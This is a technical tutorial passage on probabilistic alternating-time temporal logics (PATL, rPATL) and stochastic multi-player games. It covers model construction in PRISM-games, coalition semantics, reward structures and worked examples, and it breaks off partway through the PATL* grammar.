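# Probabilistic and reward-based extensions of alternating-time temporal logic: specifying and checking what agents can achieve

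## What these logics say about agents, and where they came from

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about, whatever the other agents do. Probabilistic ATL (PATL) extends it with a threshold on the probability that the group achieves its goal, and rPATL adds thresholds on expected reward or cost. Computer scientists use these logics to specify systems whose parts have different controllers, such as network protocols, energy management schemes and teams of robots. Software then checks whether a given model satisfies a specification.

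A typical claim is that agents 1 and 2 can make the job finish within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever agents 3 and 4 do. Chen, Forejt and colleagues introduced rPATL in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* with a very similar sentence about four nodes running a network protocol. Agents 1 and 2 form the coalition, the set of players whose joint ability is being assessed. Their goal is for the job to finish before the deadline, and 0.95 is the minimum probability they must guarantee. Agents 3 and 4 are the opponents, and "whatever" covers everything the model allows them to do, including behaviour that is malicious or harmful to themselves.

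If one step of the model lasts one second, the PATL formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F≤45 done] means that agents 1 and 2 have a strategy that gets the task done within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other agents do. If agent 2 leaves the coalition, it counts as an opponent, so the same claim about agent 1 alone is at least as hard to satisfy. The formula covers only ability, so it can be true even if agents 1 and 2 never follow such a strategy, either because they do not know of it or because it does not suit them.

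Many engineering requirements have this form. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of control software that can always stop a vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99, regardless of what other road users do. Requirements about resource use limit an expected quantity instead of a probability. For example, Chen and colleagues ask whether one sensor in a network of four can keep the expected energy used below 75 millijoules, if the algorithm terminates, whatever the other three do.

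### The coalition operator

Model checking, the technique for settling such claims, is older than ATL. A model checker takes a formula and a finite model, made up of states and the possible steps between them, and finds the states in which the formula holds. It accounts for every run of the model, whereas testing samples only some runs of a system. However, its result applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

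Temporal logic supplies the formulas. Its basic operators describe a single run, where φ and ψ stand for any conditions on states:

- *next* (X φ): φ holds in the next state;
- *until* (φ U ψ): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before that point;
- *eventually* (F φ): φ holds now or in some later state;
- *always* (G φ): φ holds now and in every later state.

A system usually has many possible runs, so a specification has to define which of them a condition applies to. In computation tree logic (CTL), which dates from 1981, a condition can apply to all runs or to at least one. That is enough for a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman argued in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* that an open system, which interacts with an environment it does not control, raises the further question of whether the system can make choices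 that achieve the goal whatever the environment chooses.

Their coalition operator, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for a set of players A, expresses this question in the logic itself. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for each history of play so far. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds in a state if the members of A can choose strategies, one each, such that every run that can result satisfies ψ. Alur and colleagues also describe this as a game between a protagonist, who moves for the players in A, and an antagonist, who moves for everyone else. The formula holds exactly when the protagonist has a winning strategy. CTL's two path quantifiers are the extreme cases, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on some run" when A contains all the players and "on all runs" when A is empty.

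The wording is "there is a strategy such that for all counter-strategies", so the coalition must choose its strategies first, and they must work against every counter-strategy. A coalition that could succeed only by knowing the others' plans in advance does not satisfy the formula. The strategies may still react to what has already happened, since they depend on the history.

One of the examples in the ATL paper is a train approaching a railway crossing. The train starts outside the gate and can stay there or request entry. The controller can grant the request, deny it or delay it. With permission, the train can enter or give the permission up. Once the train is inside, the controller can keep the gate closed or reopen it to new requests. In the starting state:

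- ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ F in_gate is false, because the controller can deny every request;
- ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ F in_gate is also false, because the train can stay outside;
- ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩ F in_gate is true;
- ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G out_of_gate is true, since a controller that always refuses keeps the train out for ever.

The corresponding CTL formula, "on some run the train enters", is true, but it doesn't specify which of the two parties could make the train enter or keep it out. Alur and colleagues found the same problem in a published verification of the cache-coherence protocol of the Gigamax machine. The designers wanted no processor to be permanently blocked from a memory cell, but their CTL formula guaranteed only that all the processors together could arrange for a given processor to read and write eventually. The ATL version guarantees that the processor can get access no matter what the others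 do, which is closer to what a designer worried about deadlock wants.

This extra precision adds little computing time. For ATL without fairness assumptions, checking time grows linearly with the size of the game and with the length of the formula. But as with CTL, the number of states typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description.

### How likely, and at what cost

In ATL's models, each combination of moves leads to exactly one next state. The models have no probabilities or quantities, so a formula can express that a coalition can force an outcome, but not how likely an uncertain outcome is or how many resources are needed to bring it about.

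Suppose that, in the railway example, one grant in ten gets lost on its way to the train, which must then send a new request. With only ATL, a modeller must let some player control the losses. The train and the controller can guarantee entry if that player belongs to their coalition, but not if it is an opponent, because an opponent could lose every grant. Both results would be the same if the loss rate were one in a billion. With probabilities in the model, an engineer can base decisions on how likely the two are to get the train through, which is 0.9 within one request, 0.99 within two and 0.999 within three. They need 1/0.9, or about 1.11, requests on average.

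Probability also matters when nothing in the system is random, because players can randomise their own choices. Alur and colleagues compare two versions of a system in which a process sets a variable x and its environment sets a variable y. In one version the environment's choice of y can depend on the new value of x, and in the other the environment must choose independently. Both versions have the same possible runs, so a logic that quantifies only over runs cannot distinguish them. ATL can, because only the environment that responds to x has a strategy for keeping the two variables equal at all times. However, the environment that chooses independently still has some control. When both variables are still false and the process is free to change x or leave it, the environment can flip a fair coin and match x at the next step with probability 1/2, whatever the process does. The process can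 keep that probability from exceeding 1/2 by flipping a fair coin of its own. ATL cannot express this intermediate degree of control.

A stochastic game can model both kinds of chance. In each state, players choose actions, and the next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the actions chosen. In a turn-based game, exactly one player chooses in each state, as at the railway crossing. In a concurrent game, players choose at the same time without seeing each other's choices. A strategy may give a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. A stochastic game with only one player is a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making under uncertainty.

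Once every player has fixed a strategy, the game becomes a purely random process in which each event has a definite probability. Each pairing of a strategy for agents 1 and 2 with a strategy for agents 3 and 4 therefore gives one probability that the job finishes in time. The opening claim is true if the coalition of agents 1 and 2 has a strategy that keeps this probability at 0.95 or more whatever strategy agents 3 and 4 use. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (Zhang and Pang, 2010) states the condition in this form: there exists a vector of strategies for the coalition such that, for all vectors of strategies for the remaining players, the probability meets the bound.

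A reward structure assigns numbers to states or actions and adds them up along a run. The numbers may stand for seconds, messages, energy or money, and are usually called costs when less is better. In the railway example, if each request has a cost of 1 and both parties cooperate, the expected total cost is the 1.11 computed above. Chen and colleagues note that a designer can also reward or penalise certain behaviour and then examine which strategies do well under that scheme. The modeller chooses the numbers, and the definition doesn't guarantee that they match what the agents in the real system are trying to achieve.

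### The line of descent

ATL appeared at a conference in 1997 and in its full journal version in 2002. Probability had entered temporal logic separately. Hansson and Jonsson's probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) of 1994 put probability thresholds on the runs of purely random processes, and Bianco and de Alfaro extended its algorithms to Markov decision processes in 1995. In 2007 Chen and Lu's *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm* introduced PATL, which combines ATL's coalitions with PCTL's thresholds, and a richer variant, PATL\*, which allows free combinations of temporal operators inside a goal. Chen, Forejt and colleagues added rewards in 2012 and called the result rPATL. They restricted it to turn-based games, built a model checker on top of the existing tool PRISM, and published an extended journal version under the same title in 2013. In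 2018 Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extended the logic to concurrent games. Their *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, from the same year, allowed players to have separate goals that need not conflict, using Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Their 2020 article combined and extended both papers. The latest work deals with probabilities that are not known exactly. He and Parker's *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) lets each transition probability range over an interval and computes guarantees for the worst case. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a similar problem for PATL when agents have bounded memory and observe only part of the state.

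Most of these steps removed an assumption that users had found hard to defend. The turn-based games of 2012 suit components that act under a scheduler, but they let each player see the previous move before choosing, which is often unrealistic for agents that act simultaneously. Treating everyone outside the coalition as an enemy gives safe guarantees but can hide better outcomes. In some of their case studies, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that equilibria gave collaborating agents better-performing strategies than the purely adversarial reading did. Exact probabilities are doubtful when they are estimated from data, which He and Parker note is normal in model-based reinforcement learning.

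In the first application of rPATL, Chen and colleagues analysed an algorithm for managing household energy use and found that users could have a strong incentive to deviate from it. They proposed a modification to remove this incentive. A check that assumed every household would follow the algorithm could not have revealed the problem, because it would not have examined what a household could gain by deviating.

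Other extensions of ATL add features that rPATL does not cover. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) list imperfect information, knowledge and explicit quantification over strategies among them. They also note that checking ATL takes polynomial time, whereas checking the more expressive ATL\*, in which temporal operators combine freely, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. They present their October 2025 tool as the first available implementation for full ATL\* over infinite runs.

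Checking a claim like the one about agents 1 to 4 requires building the game, writing the requirement as a formula, and computing the best value that the coalition can guarantee. Separate goals, uncertain probabilities and partial observability each change that computation, and some requirements need a different logic. Deciding what the result implies for an agent that maximises reward, including one that learned its behaviour in training, then takes judgement.

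## Building the game: players, moves, chance and rewards

Before we can check whether agents 1 and 2 can finish their job in time, we have to describe the system as a finite stochastic game. The answer accounts only for the options in that game.

### Two formal definitions

Chen and colleagues define a turn-based game as a tuple ⟨Π, S, A, (Sᵢ), Δ, AP, χ⟩, where:

- Π is a finite set of players;
- S is a finite set of states;
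- A is a finite set of actions;
- the sets Sᵢ divide S among the players, so that each state belongs to exactly one of them;
- Δ is the transition function, which gives a probability distribution Δ(s, a) over next states for each state s and each action a available there (every state has at least one);
- AP is a set of atomic propositions, such as "done";
- χ gives the propositions that are true in each state.

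One of their examples has three players and four states. Player 1 owns s0 and s3, player 2 owns s1 and player 3 owns s2. In s0, action a leads to s1 with probability 0.7 and back to s0 with probability 0.3, while action b leads to s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each. Suppose player 1 picks a and then b, and players 2 and 3 both pick b, which leads from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3 with probability 1. The run s0, s0, s1, s2, s3 then has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

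For concurrent games, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a tuple (N, S, S̄, A, Δ, δ, AP, L). Here N is the set of players, S̄ contains the initial states, L labels states with propositions, and S and AP are as before. The remaining components replace the ownership of states:

- A contains joint actions, which are tuples with one action per player. Each player i has its own action set Aᵢ and an idle action ⊥;
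- Δ gives the actions available in each state, and a player who has none there plays ⊥;
- δ(s, (a₁, …, aₙ)) is the distribution over next states, which depends on what all the players chose.

Rock-paper-scissors fits this definition with four states. In s0 each player has three actions, which makes nine joint actions. Each joint action leads with certainty to s1 (player 1 has won), s2 (player 2 has won) or s3 (a draw), and from any of these states a restart action leads back to s0. A turn-based game is the special case in which exactly one player has a real choice in each state.

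A strategy σᵢ maps each finite path to a probability distribution over the actions available to player i in the path's last state. Each step of a path then has probability ∏ᵢ σᵢ(history)(aᵢ) × δ(s, a)(s′), and the probability of the path is the product of its step probabilities. If both players choose uniformly at random, rock against scissors has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Player 1 wins with three of the nine action pairs, so it wins each round with probability 1/3.

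### Merging players into two sides

The coalition game turns any of these games into a two-player game. In the turn-based case, the new player 1 owns all the states that belonged to coalition members, and the new player 2 owns the rest. In the example above, if players 1 and 3 form the coalition, the new player 1 owns s0, s2 and s3, and the new player 2 owns s1. States, probabilities and labels stay the same.

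In the concurrent case, the merged player chooses a tuple with one action for each member. If each member has three actions, the merged player has nine actions when there are two members and 27 when there are three.

The merged player can also randomise over whole tuples of actions, which separate agents may not be able to do. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each choose left or right, and succeed if they pick the same side and agent 3, choosing at the same moment, picks the other. A merged player can toss one coin for both agents and succeed with probability 1/2 whatever agent 3 does. If the two agents randomise independently, choosing left with probabilities p and q, the success probability they can guarantee is the smaller of pq and (1−p)(1−q), which is at most 1/4. The value of the coalition game is therefore realistic only if the members share a source of randomness that agent 3 cannot observe.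 Merging the opponents gives them the same advantage, which makes the coalition's guarantee more conservative.

### Who plays, and in what order

A party should be a player if its choices matter and the modeller doesn't want to fix them in advance. In *PRISM-games 3.0*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues give the example of a protocol for transferring information so that neither side can later deny having taken part. To find the worst-case probability that a dishonest recipient gets the information by a given time, it is enough to model only the recipient's choices. When they made the honest sender a player too, they could look for its best defence, and found that the sender can delay the recipient but not stop it.

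If a party is left out of the set of players, the analysis cannot show what it could gain by deviating. In their study of household energy use, Chen and colleagues made every household a player and used the transition probabilities to represent the distribution manager, which contacts households at random.

A scheduler decides whose turn it is. If it rotates through the components or picks one at random, it belongs in the transitions. If nobody knows how it works, it can be a player. A guarantee proved with the scheduler outside the coalition holds for every order of turns. Putting it in the coalition assumes that it will choose the order that suits the coalition best, which is rarely a safe assumption.

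Turn-based games suit systems in which each party sees the previous move before acting, such as a controller that answers a train's request. They also take less computation to solve. But if the real moves are simultaneous, imposing an order gives an advantage to whoever moves second. In repeated rock-paper-scissors with simultaneous moves, player 1's best guaranteed probability of winning a round before player 2 does is 1/2. In a turn-based version, it is 0 if player 1 always moves first and 1 if player 1 always moves second. Kwiatkowska and colleagues met the same problem in a model of two investors playing against a stock market. In the turn-based version, the market could respond to the investors' choices, which made the investors' guaranteed profits artificially low.

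### Chance or an opponent's choice

Chance is the right model for events whose frequencies stay the same whatever strategy the coalition adopts, such as radio noise or a coin the protocol tosses. An opponent's choices don't meet this condition, even if their past frequencies are known.

Suppose player 2 has so far played rock in 40% of rounds, and paper and scissors in 30% each. A modeller who treats these figures as chance gets a Markov decision process in which player 1's best strategy is always to play paper. Paper wins a round with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.3, so player 1 wins first with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But an opponent who notices the pattern switches to scissors, and the probability drops to 0. If player 2 is modelled as a player instead, the model checker returns a lower probability, 1/2, and a strategy that achieves it against any opponent. Treating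 an adversary as chance thus produces a predicted probability that is too high and a strategy that is easy to exploit.

The reverse error is to treat chance as an opponent. The resulting guarantee is valid but often too weak to use, as with the lost grants at the railway crossing. When an event is random but its probability is known only roughly, the model can use an interval of probabilities, which is a middle option between a fixed probability and an opponent's free choice.

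### What goes into the state

A state has to contain everything that affects the available actions, the probabilities of their outcomes, the rewards and the labels. In a published PRISM-games example, two users with limited energy share a wireless channel, and the state includes each user's remaining energy. Without it, the users could transmit forever, so the model would allow them to send more messages than they really can.

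Every player can see the whole state, because strategies take the full history as input. In a concurrent game, only the other players' current moves are hidden. If a modeller stores a password in a state variable, the attacker can therefore read it, and the computed risk is too high. If the coalition sees too much, its computed guarantee is too optimistic. Chen and colleagues note that the working sensors in their sensor network model know which of the others are faulty, and therefore treat the computed performance as an upper bound.

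### Rewards as measurements and as objectives

In the concurrent setting, a reward structure is a pair r = (r_A, r_S). The function r_S gives a number for each state, and r_A gives a number for each state and joint action. Over the first k steps, a run with states s₀, s₁, … and joint actions a₀, a₁, … accumulates

Σ (r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_S(sᵢ)), for i from 0 to k − 1.

Chen and colleagues use only non-negative state rewards, so rewarding an action requires an extra state that the game passes through when a player takes that action. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also allow negative rewards, with restrictions for some properties that have no time limit.

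State rewards suit quantities that build up while a condition lasts, such as time spent waiting. Action rewards suit events, such as two users transmitting at once. Mixing them up leads to miscounting. In the wireless example, a user receives a state reward of 1 whenever the variable s1 equals 1, meaning the user's last transmission succeeded. This counts messages correctly only because waiting resets s1 to 0. If s1 stayed at 1, the user would earn another point for every step after its first success, and a strategy that maximised the total would send one message early and then stop.

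An analyst can use rewards to measure something or to represent what an agent is trying to achieve, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In the sensor network, Chen and colleagues use rewards to measure energy consumption. They set power use at 10 milliwatts for communicating and 1 milliwatt for exploring, with each activity lasting 0.1 seconds, so one message uses 1 millijoule and one exploration uses 0.1. In the energy study, the reward represents what a household wants, defined as the number of its jobs running divided by their cost. The cost per step of each running job equals the number of jobs running in the whole neighbourhood, so five jobs cost 25 in total.

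The two kinds of reward look the same in the model and differ only when a formula optimises one of them. Suppose a robot can take a route that needs 10 minutes and 8 kilojoules, or one that needs 15 minutes and 5 kilojoules. A query for the minimum energy returns 5 kilojoules, but a robot that aims to save time will use 8. To get the second figure, the analyst first computes the strategy that minimises time and then evaluates energy under it. PRISM-games' *Instructions* list strategy synthesis, the computation of such a strategy, as available for all property types.

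Giving the opponents a reward structure of their own doesn't help either, because only an equilibrium formula can treat it as their goal.

### A model in PRISM-games

PRISM-games is the standard tool for rPATL. The following model adapts its published rock-paper-scissors example, with some names changed and the commands reordered.

```
csg

player player1 hand1 endplayer
player player2 hand2 endplayer

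module hand1
  [r1] true -> true;
  [p1] true -> true;
  [s1] true -> true;
endmodule

module hand2 = hand1 [ r1=r2, p1=p2, s1=s2 ] endmodule

module referee
  win : [-1..2];
  [r1,r2] true -> (win'=0);
  [p1,p2] true -> (win'=0);
  [s1,s2] true -> (win'=0);
  [r1,s2] true -> (win'=1);
  [p1,r2] true -> (win'=1);
  [s1,p2] true -> (win'=1);
  [r1,p2] true -> (win'=2);
  [p1,s2] true -> (win'=2);
  [s1,r2] true -> (win'=2);
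endmodule

rewards "score1"
  [r1,s2] true : 1;
  [p1,r2] true : 1;
  [s1,p2] true : 1;
  [r1,p2] true : -1;
  [p1,s2] true : -1;
  [s1,r2] true : -1;
endrewards
```

The keyword `csg` in the first line declares a concurrent stochastic game. Each `player` line names a player and the module it controls.

A module contains variables and commands. A command consists of an action label in square brackets, a condition under which the action is available, an arrow, and an update to the variables. In `hand1` the labels stand for rock, paper and scissors. The condition `true` makes all three always available, and the update `true` changes nothing, since the module has no variables. The line for `hand2` copies the module and renames its actions, because two players in a concurrent game may not share an action label.

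The `referee` module belongs to no player. Its variable `win` starts at −1, the lowest value in its range, and afterwards holds 0 for a draw or the number of the player who won the last round. In the commands, `win'` denotes the value of `win` after the step. A module without a player must leave no choices open, and this one meets that requirement because it has exactly one command for each of the nine pairs of actions.

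The `rewards` block defines an action reward: 1 for player 1's three winning pairs, −1 for the losing pairs, and 0 for draws, which need no line. Properties go in a separate file:

```
<<player1>> Pmax=? [ win!=2 U win=1 ]
<<player1>> R{"score1"}max=? [ C<=10 ]
```

The first query returns the highest probability with which player 1 can ensure a win before player 2 does. In the query, `!=` means "is not equal to" and `U` is the until operator. The answer is 1/2, which player 1 achieves by playing each action with probability 1/3. The second query returns the highest expected score that player 1 can guarantee over ten rounds, which is 0.

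This model has no random transitions. The wireless example has them, in a module for the channel that contains this command:

```
[t1,t2] true -> q2 : (c'=false) + (1-q2) : (c'=true);
```

When both users transmit, the command sets the collision variable `c` to false with probability q2 and to true otherwise. Both users' modules then read the new value `c'`, so their transmissions succeed or fail together. With q2 = 0.75, both succeed with probability 0.75. If each module drew its own outcome, that probability would fall to 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The older turn-based language allowed only separate draws, which was one reason Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to extend it for concurrent games.

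In PRISM-games, the first line of a turn-based game model is `smg`, and players are assigned action labels or modules. The tool's *Modelling Language* page states that it reports an error if any state has transitions belonging to more than one player. This error can alert a modeller to simultaneous choices they had overlooked.

### What the tool supports

PRISM-games handles turn-based games, concurrent games and turn-based timed games, in which clocks measure real time. Some properties work for only one type. For example, PRISM-games supports long-run averages and combinations of several objectives only for turn-based games. None of the three types lets a modeller hide part of the state from a player, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues named as future work in 2020. The software is free, under the GNU General Public License. The news page of PRISM, the tool it extends, gives these dates for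 its main releases:

| Release | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| First release | February 2012 | Model checking for stochastic multi-player games |
| 2.0 | October 2015 | More reward properties, strategies for several objectives, proofs that treat components separately |
| 3.0 | May 2020 | Concurrent games, equilibria, timed games |
| 3.2 | November 2023 | Symbolic model checking for turn-based games, more kinds of equilibrium |
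| 3.2.2 | January 2026 | Support for the UMB file format |

UMB (Unified Markov Binary) is a common format for probabilistic models. According to pmc-tools' *Many Tools Support the UMB Format*, PRISM-games can import and export turn-based games in this format. The model checker Storm can do the same with stochastic games, so an analyst can move a turn-based model between the two tools.

### How quickly games grow

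The size of the state space often decides what a modeller can include. Chen and colleagues' energy model covers three days in 48 steps, with jobs that last between one and four steps. It has to keep track of the jobs in every household, and they report these figures for it:

| Households | States | Transitions | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 743,904 | 2,145,120 | 14.5 s | 61.9 s |
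| 6 | 2,384,369 | 7,260,756 | 55.0 s | 221.7 s |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 19,678,246 | 210.7 s | 1,054.8 s |

Adding two more households multiplies the number of states by 8.4 and the total time by almost 17. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of households, and the researchers could not analyse more than seven households. If each further household multiplied the number of states by 2.6, as the seventh did, a neighbourhood of ten would have roughly 110 million.

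Giving variables fewer possible values keeps the model smaller. In the sensor network, each sensor stores one of three targets and one of two confidence levels, so five sensors have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. A third confidence level would raise this to 9⁵ = 59,049. Even with two levels, the complete model grows from 1,240 states for three sensors to 100,032 for five. Symbolic model checking, which release 3.2 added for turn-based games, represents sets of states compactly instead of listing them one by one, and works best when the model has a regular structure.

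In concurrent games, the number of choices in each state also affects solving time, because the tool has to solve a small game in every state at every step of the computation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' model of two robots crossing a grid has 159,202 states but 10.8 million transitions, or about 68 per state, compared with about three per state in the energy model. Their largest concurrent example, in which three users send messages over a shared channel, had 3.3 million states and took 52 minutes to check. The number of players has little direct effect on solving time, since the coalition game always has two.

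## Writing a requirement about probability

Once the game exists, a modeller can write a requirement about probability as a PATL formula, which is either true or false in each state. Similar-looking formulas can have very different meanings, so the exact definitions matter.

### Syntax and meaning

PATL has two kinds of formula. State formulas (φ) describe states, and path formulas (ψ) describe runs. In Chen and colleagues' version, the grammar is:

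φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P⋈q [ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ

Here a is an atomic proposition, C is a set of players, q is a rational number from 0 to 1, k is a number of steps, and ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >. Chen and Lu's original definition also allowed =. According to *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), later work excluded it, partly because it made model checking difficult.

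Next (X) and until (U) have the same meanings as in ATL, and F φ is short for true U φ. The bounded until φ₁ U≤k φ₂ requires φ₂ to hold after at most k steps and φ₁ to hold in every state before that. Zero steps count, so a run that starts in a state where φ holds satisfies F φ.

The state formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P⋈q [ψ] is true in state s if, in the coalition game, the merged coalition has a strategy σ₁ such that every opposing strategy σ₂ gives

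Pr(ψ, starting from s, under σ₁ and σ₂) ⋈ q.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example with "next" (X). Two companies share a river, and at every step each either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. When the water quality is normal, it rises to high if both treat, and becomes high or low with probability 0.5 each if only one does. The normal state therefore satisfies ⟨⟨company1⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [X high], because company 1 can guarantee this probability by treating its own wastewater. The two companies together can make the probability 1.

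### The same target with different coalitions

In Chen and colleagues' four-state game from the previous section, the target is s3, the only state with the label t. In s0, player 1's action a leads to s1 with probability 0.7 and back to s0 with probability 0.3, while b leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. In s1, player 2 can stay with action a or go to s2 with b. In s2, player 3 can go to s3 with action b or avoid it with a.

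The formula ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F t] is true in s0, s2 and s3, and false in s1. State s3 is already the target, and in s2 player 3 moves there directly. In s1 player 2 can stay for ever. In s0 player 1 chooses b, which leads to s2 with probability 0.5 and to s1 with probability 0.5. Action a would be worse, because it leads only to s1 or back to s0.

By contrast, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F t] is true only in s3. Every route to s3 from another state passes through s2. Players 1 and 2 can bring the run to s2, but player 3 controls that state and can choose a on every visit.

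The highest probability of reaching t that each coalition can guarantee follows from the same reasoning:

| Coalition | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Players 2 and 3 do not need player 1. Player 1 can delay them by repeating action a, but the probability of still being in s0 after n steps is 0.3ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

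### Asking for the number itself

A table like this comes from numerical queries, which replace the threshold with "=?". Chen and colleagues define two of them:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ψ] = sup over σ₁ of inf over σ₂ of Pr(ψ)

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Pmin=? [ψ] = inf over σ₁ of sup over σ₂ of Pr(ψ)

In the first query, the coalition tries to raise the probability and its opponents try to lower it. In the second they swap aims, so Pmin=? gives the lowest upper bound on the probability that the coalition can guarantee. This suits undesirable events, such as a crash. A numerical query is often more useful than a threshold because it shows how close a system came to meeting the requirement. In s0, for example, players 1 and 3 satisfy P≥0.5 but not P>0.5, and a result of "false" for the second formula would not show that the highest probability they can guarantee is exactly 0.5.

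People who know PRISM from one-player models can misread these queries. In those models, Pmin=? and Pmax=? return the minimum and maximum probability over all strategies, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains. In a game, the result also depends on the coalition. If the coalition is empty, every player is an opponent, so by the definition ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ Pmax=? returns the lowest probability that any combination of strategies can produce. For reaching t from s0, it returns 0, while ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ Pmin=? returns 1.

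An example in PRISM's manual divides the probability that component A fails by the probability that any component fails. The result is a conditional probability when the model has no nondeterministic choices. In a game, dividing one Pmax=? result by another may not give a conditional probability, because the two maxima can come from different strategies.

### When a coalition falls short

Suppose ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] is false. The definition then implies that for each strategy of C, the remaining players have some reply that brings the probability below q. It leaves open whether they need to know C's strategy to find that reply. In a turn-based game they don't, because such games are *determined*: the highest probability that C can guarantee equals the lowest ceiling that the others can impose. Chen and colleagues use this result to derive the equivalence

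⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] ≡ ¬⟨⟨Π∖C⟩⟩ P<q [ψ],

where Π∖C is the set of players outside C. So C can ensure at least q exactly when the others cannot ensure less than q. In s0, player 2 can keep the probability of reaching t down to 0.5 by staying in s1, but cannot bring it any lower if players 1 and 3 play well. With simultaneous moves, players may be able to approach the value without reaching it, so thresholds exactly equal to the value need separate treatment.

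Because the game is determined, if agents 1 and 2 cannot guarantee a probability of 0.95, then agents 3 and 4 have a strategy that defeats every plan agents 1 and 2 could choose. The analyst can compute that strategy and look for the weakness it exploits.

The negation of "C can ensure at least q" is a statement about what the *other* players can do. It does not mean that C can ensure less than q. In s0, players 1 and 3 have one strategy that ensures a probability of at least 0.5 and another that ensures less than 0.5, because player 3 can refuse to enter s3.

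### Deriving "always"

The grammar has no operator for "always", but inverting the threshold provides one:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [¬ψ] ≡ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≤1−q [ψ].

Zhang and Pang's proof is short. Once all players have fixed their strategies, the probabilities of ψ and ¬ψ add up to 1, so any strategy that keeps one of them at q or more keeps the other at 1−q or less. Since "always safe" means "never unsafe",

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.99 [G safe] ≡ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≤0.01 [F ¬safe].

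The coalition stays the same here, whereas the determinacy equivalence replaces it with its opponents.

The same method gives *release*. The formula reset R alarm means that the alarm stays on up to and including the moment of a reset, or forever if there is no reset. It is the negation of ¬reset U ¬alarm, so PATL can express it by inverting the threshold on that until formula. ATL has no threshold to invert, and its original grammar allows the negation only outside the coalition operator, where it turns "C can" into "C cannot". *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) proves that original ATL cannot express release, even though it has a separate "always" operator.

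### Nested formulas and changes of plan

A state formula may contain a coalition operator, so one claim about ability can appear inside another. When a run reaches a state where the inner operator applies, the players choose their strategies again. Baier, Brázdil and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Game Logic* that ATL does not pass the outer strategy on to the inner formula, and PATL follows the same rule.

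Suppose a robot takes one step along a corridor to a junction. There it can turn left, which delivers a parcel, or right, which charges its battery. Either turn ends the task. In the corridor, this formula is true:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [X (⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [X delivered] ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [X charged])]

At the junction, the robot has a plan that delivers the parcel with probability 1 and another that charges the battery with probability 1, but no single plan does both. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, it achieves each goal with probability only 1/2. Someone who reads the formula as "the robot has a plan that delivers the parcel and charges the battery" will accept a robot that cannot do the job. The formula for that requirement is ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [F (delivered ∧ charged)], which is false at the junction.

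Naming a different coalition in the inner operator can also mislead. In the four-state game, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥1 [F ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ P≥1 [F t]] is true in s0 because players 1 and 2 can bring the run to s2, where player 3 can reach t but may choose not to.

The change of strategy does no harm if the coalition is the same and the inner formula has one goal to reach. Suppose C can reach, with probability 0.9, a state from which it can reach t with probability 0.9. C can use a single strategy that follows the first plan until it reaches such a state and then switches to the second. This strategy guarantees t with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is lower than either bound in the formula.

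Some requirements should allow an agent to change its plan. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, a banker wants a strategy that earns at least $100,000 within a year with probability 0.9. The banker also wants to be able, at any time, to have $120,000 available within a day, whatever happens to the rest of the money. This second demand describes an emergency exit, so it should not tie the banker to the original investment plan. Other requirements do need one plan throughout, and some logics support this by keeping a strategy in force across nested operators. One example is ATL with strategy context, which *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) describes.

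### PATL\* and rPATL\*

In PATL each temporal operator needs its own coalition operator, which is why nesting is so common. PATL\* removes this restriction by letting path formulas contain other path formulas:

ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

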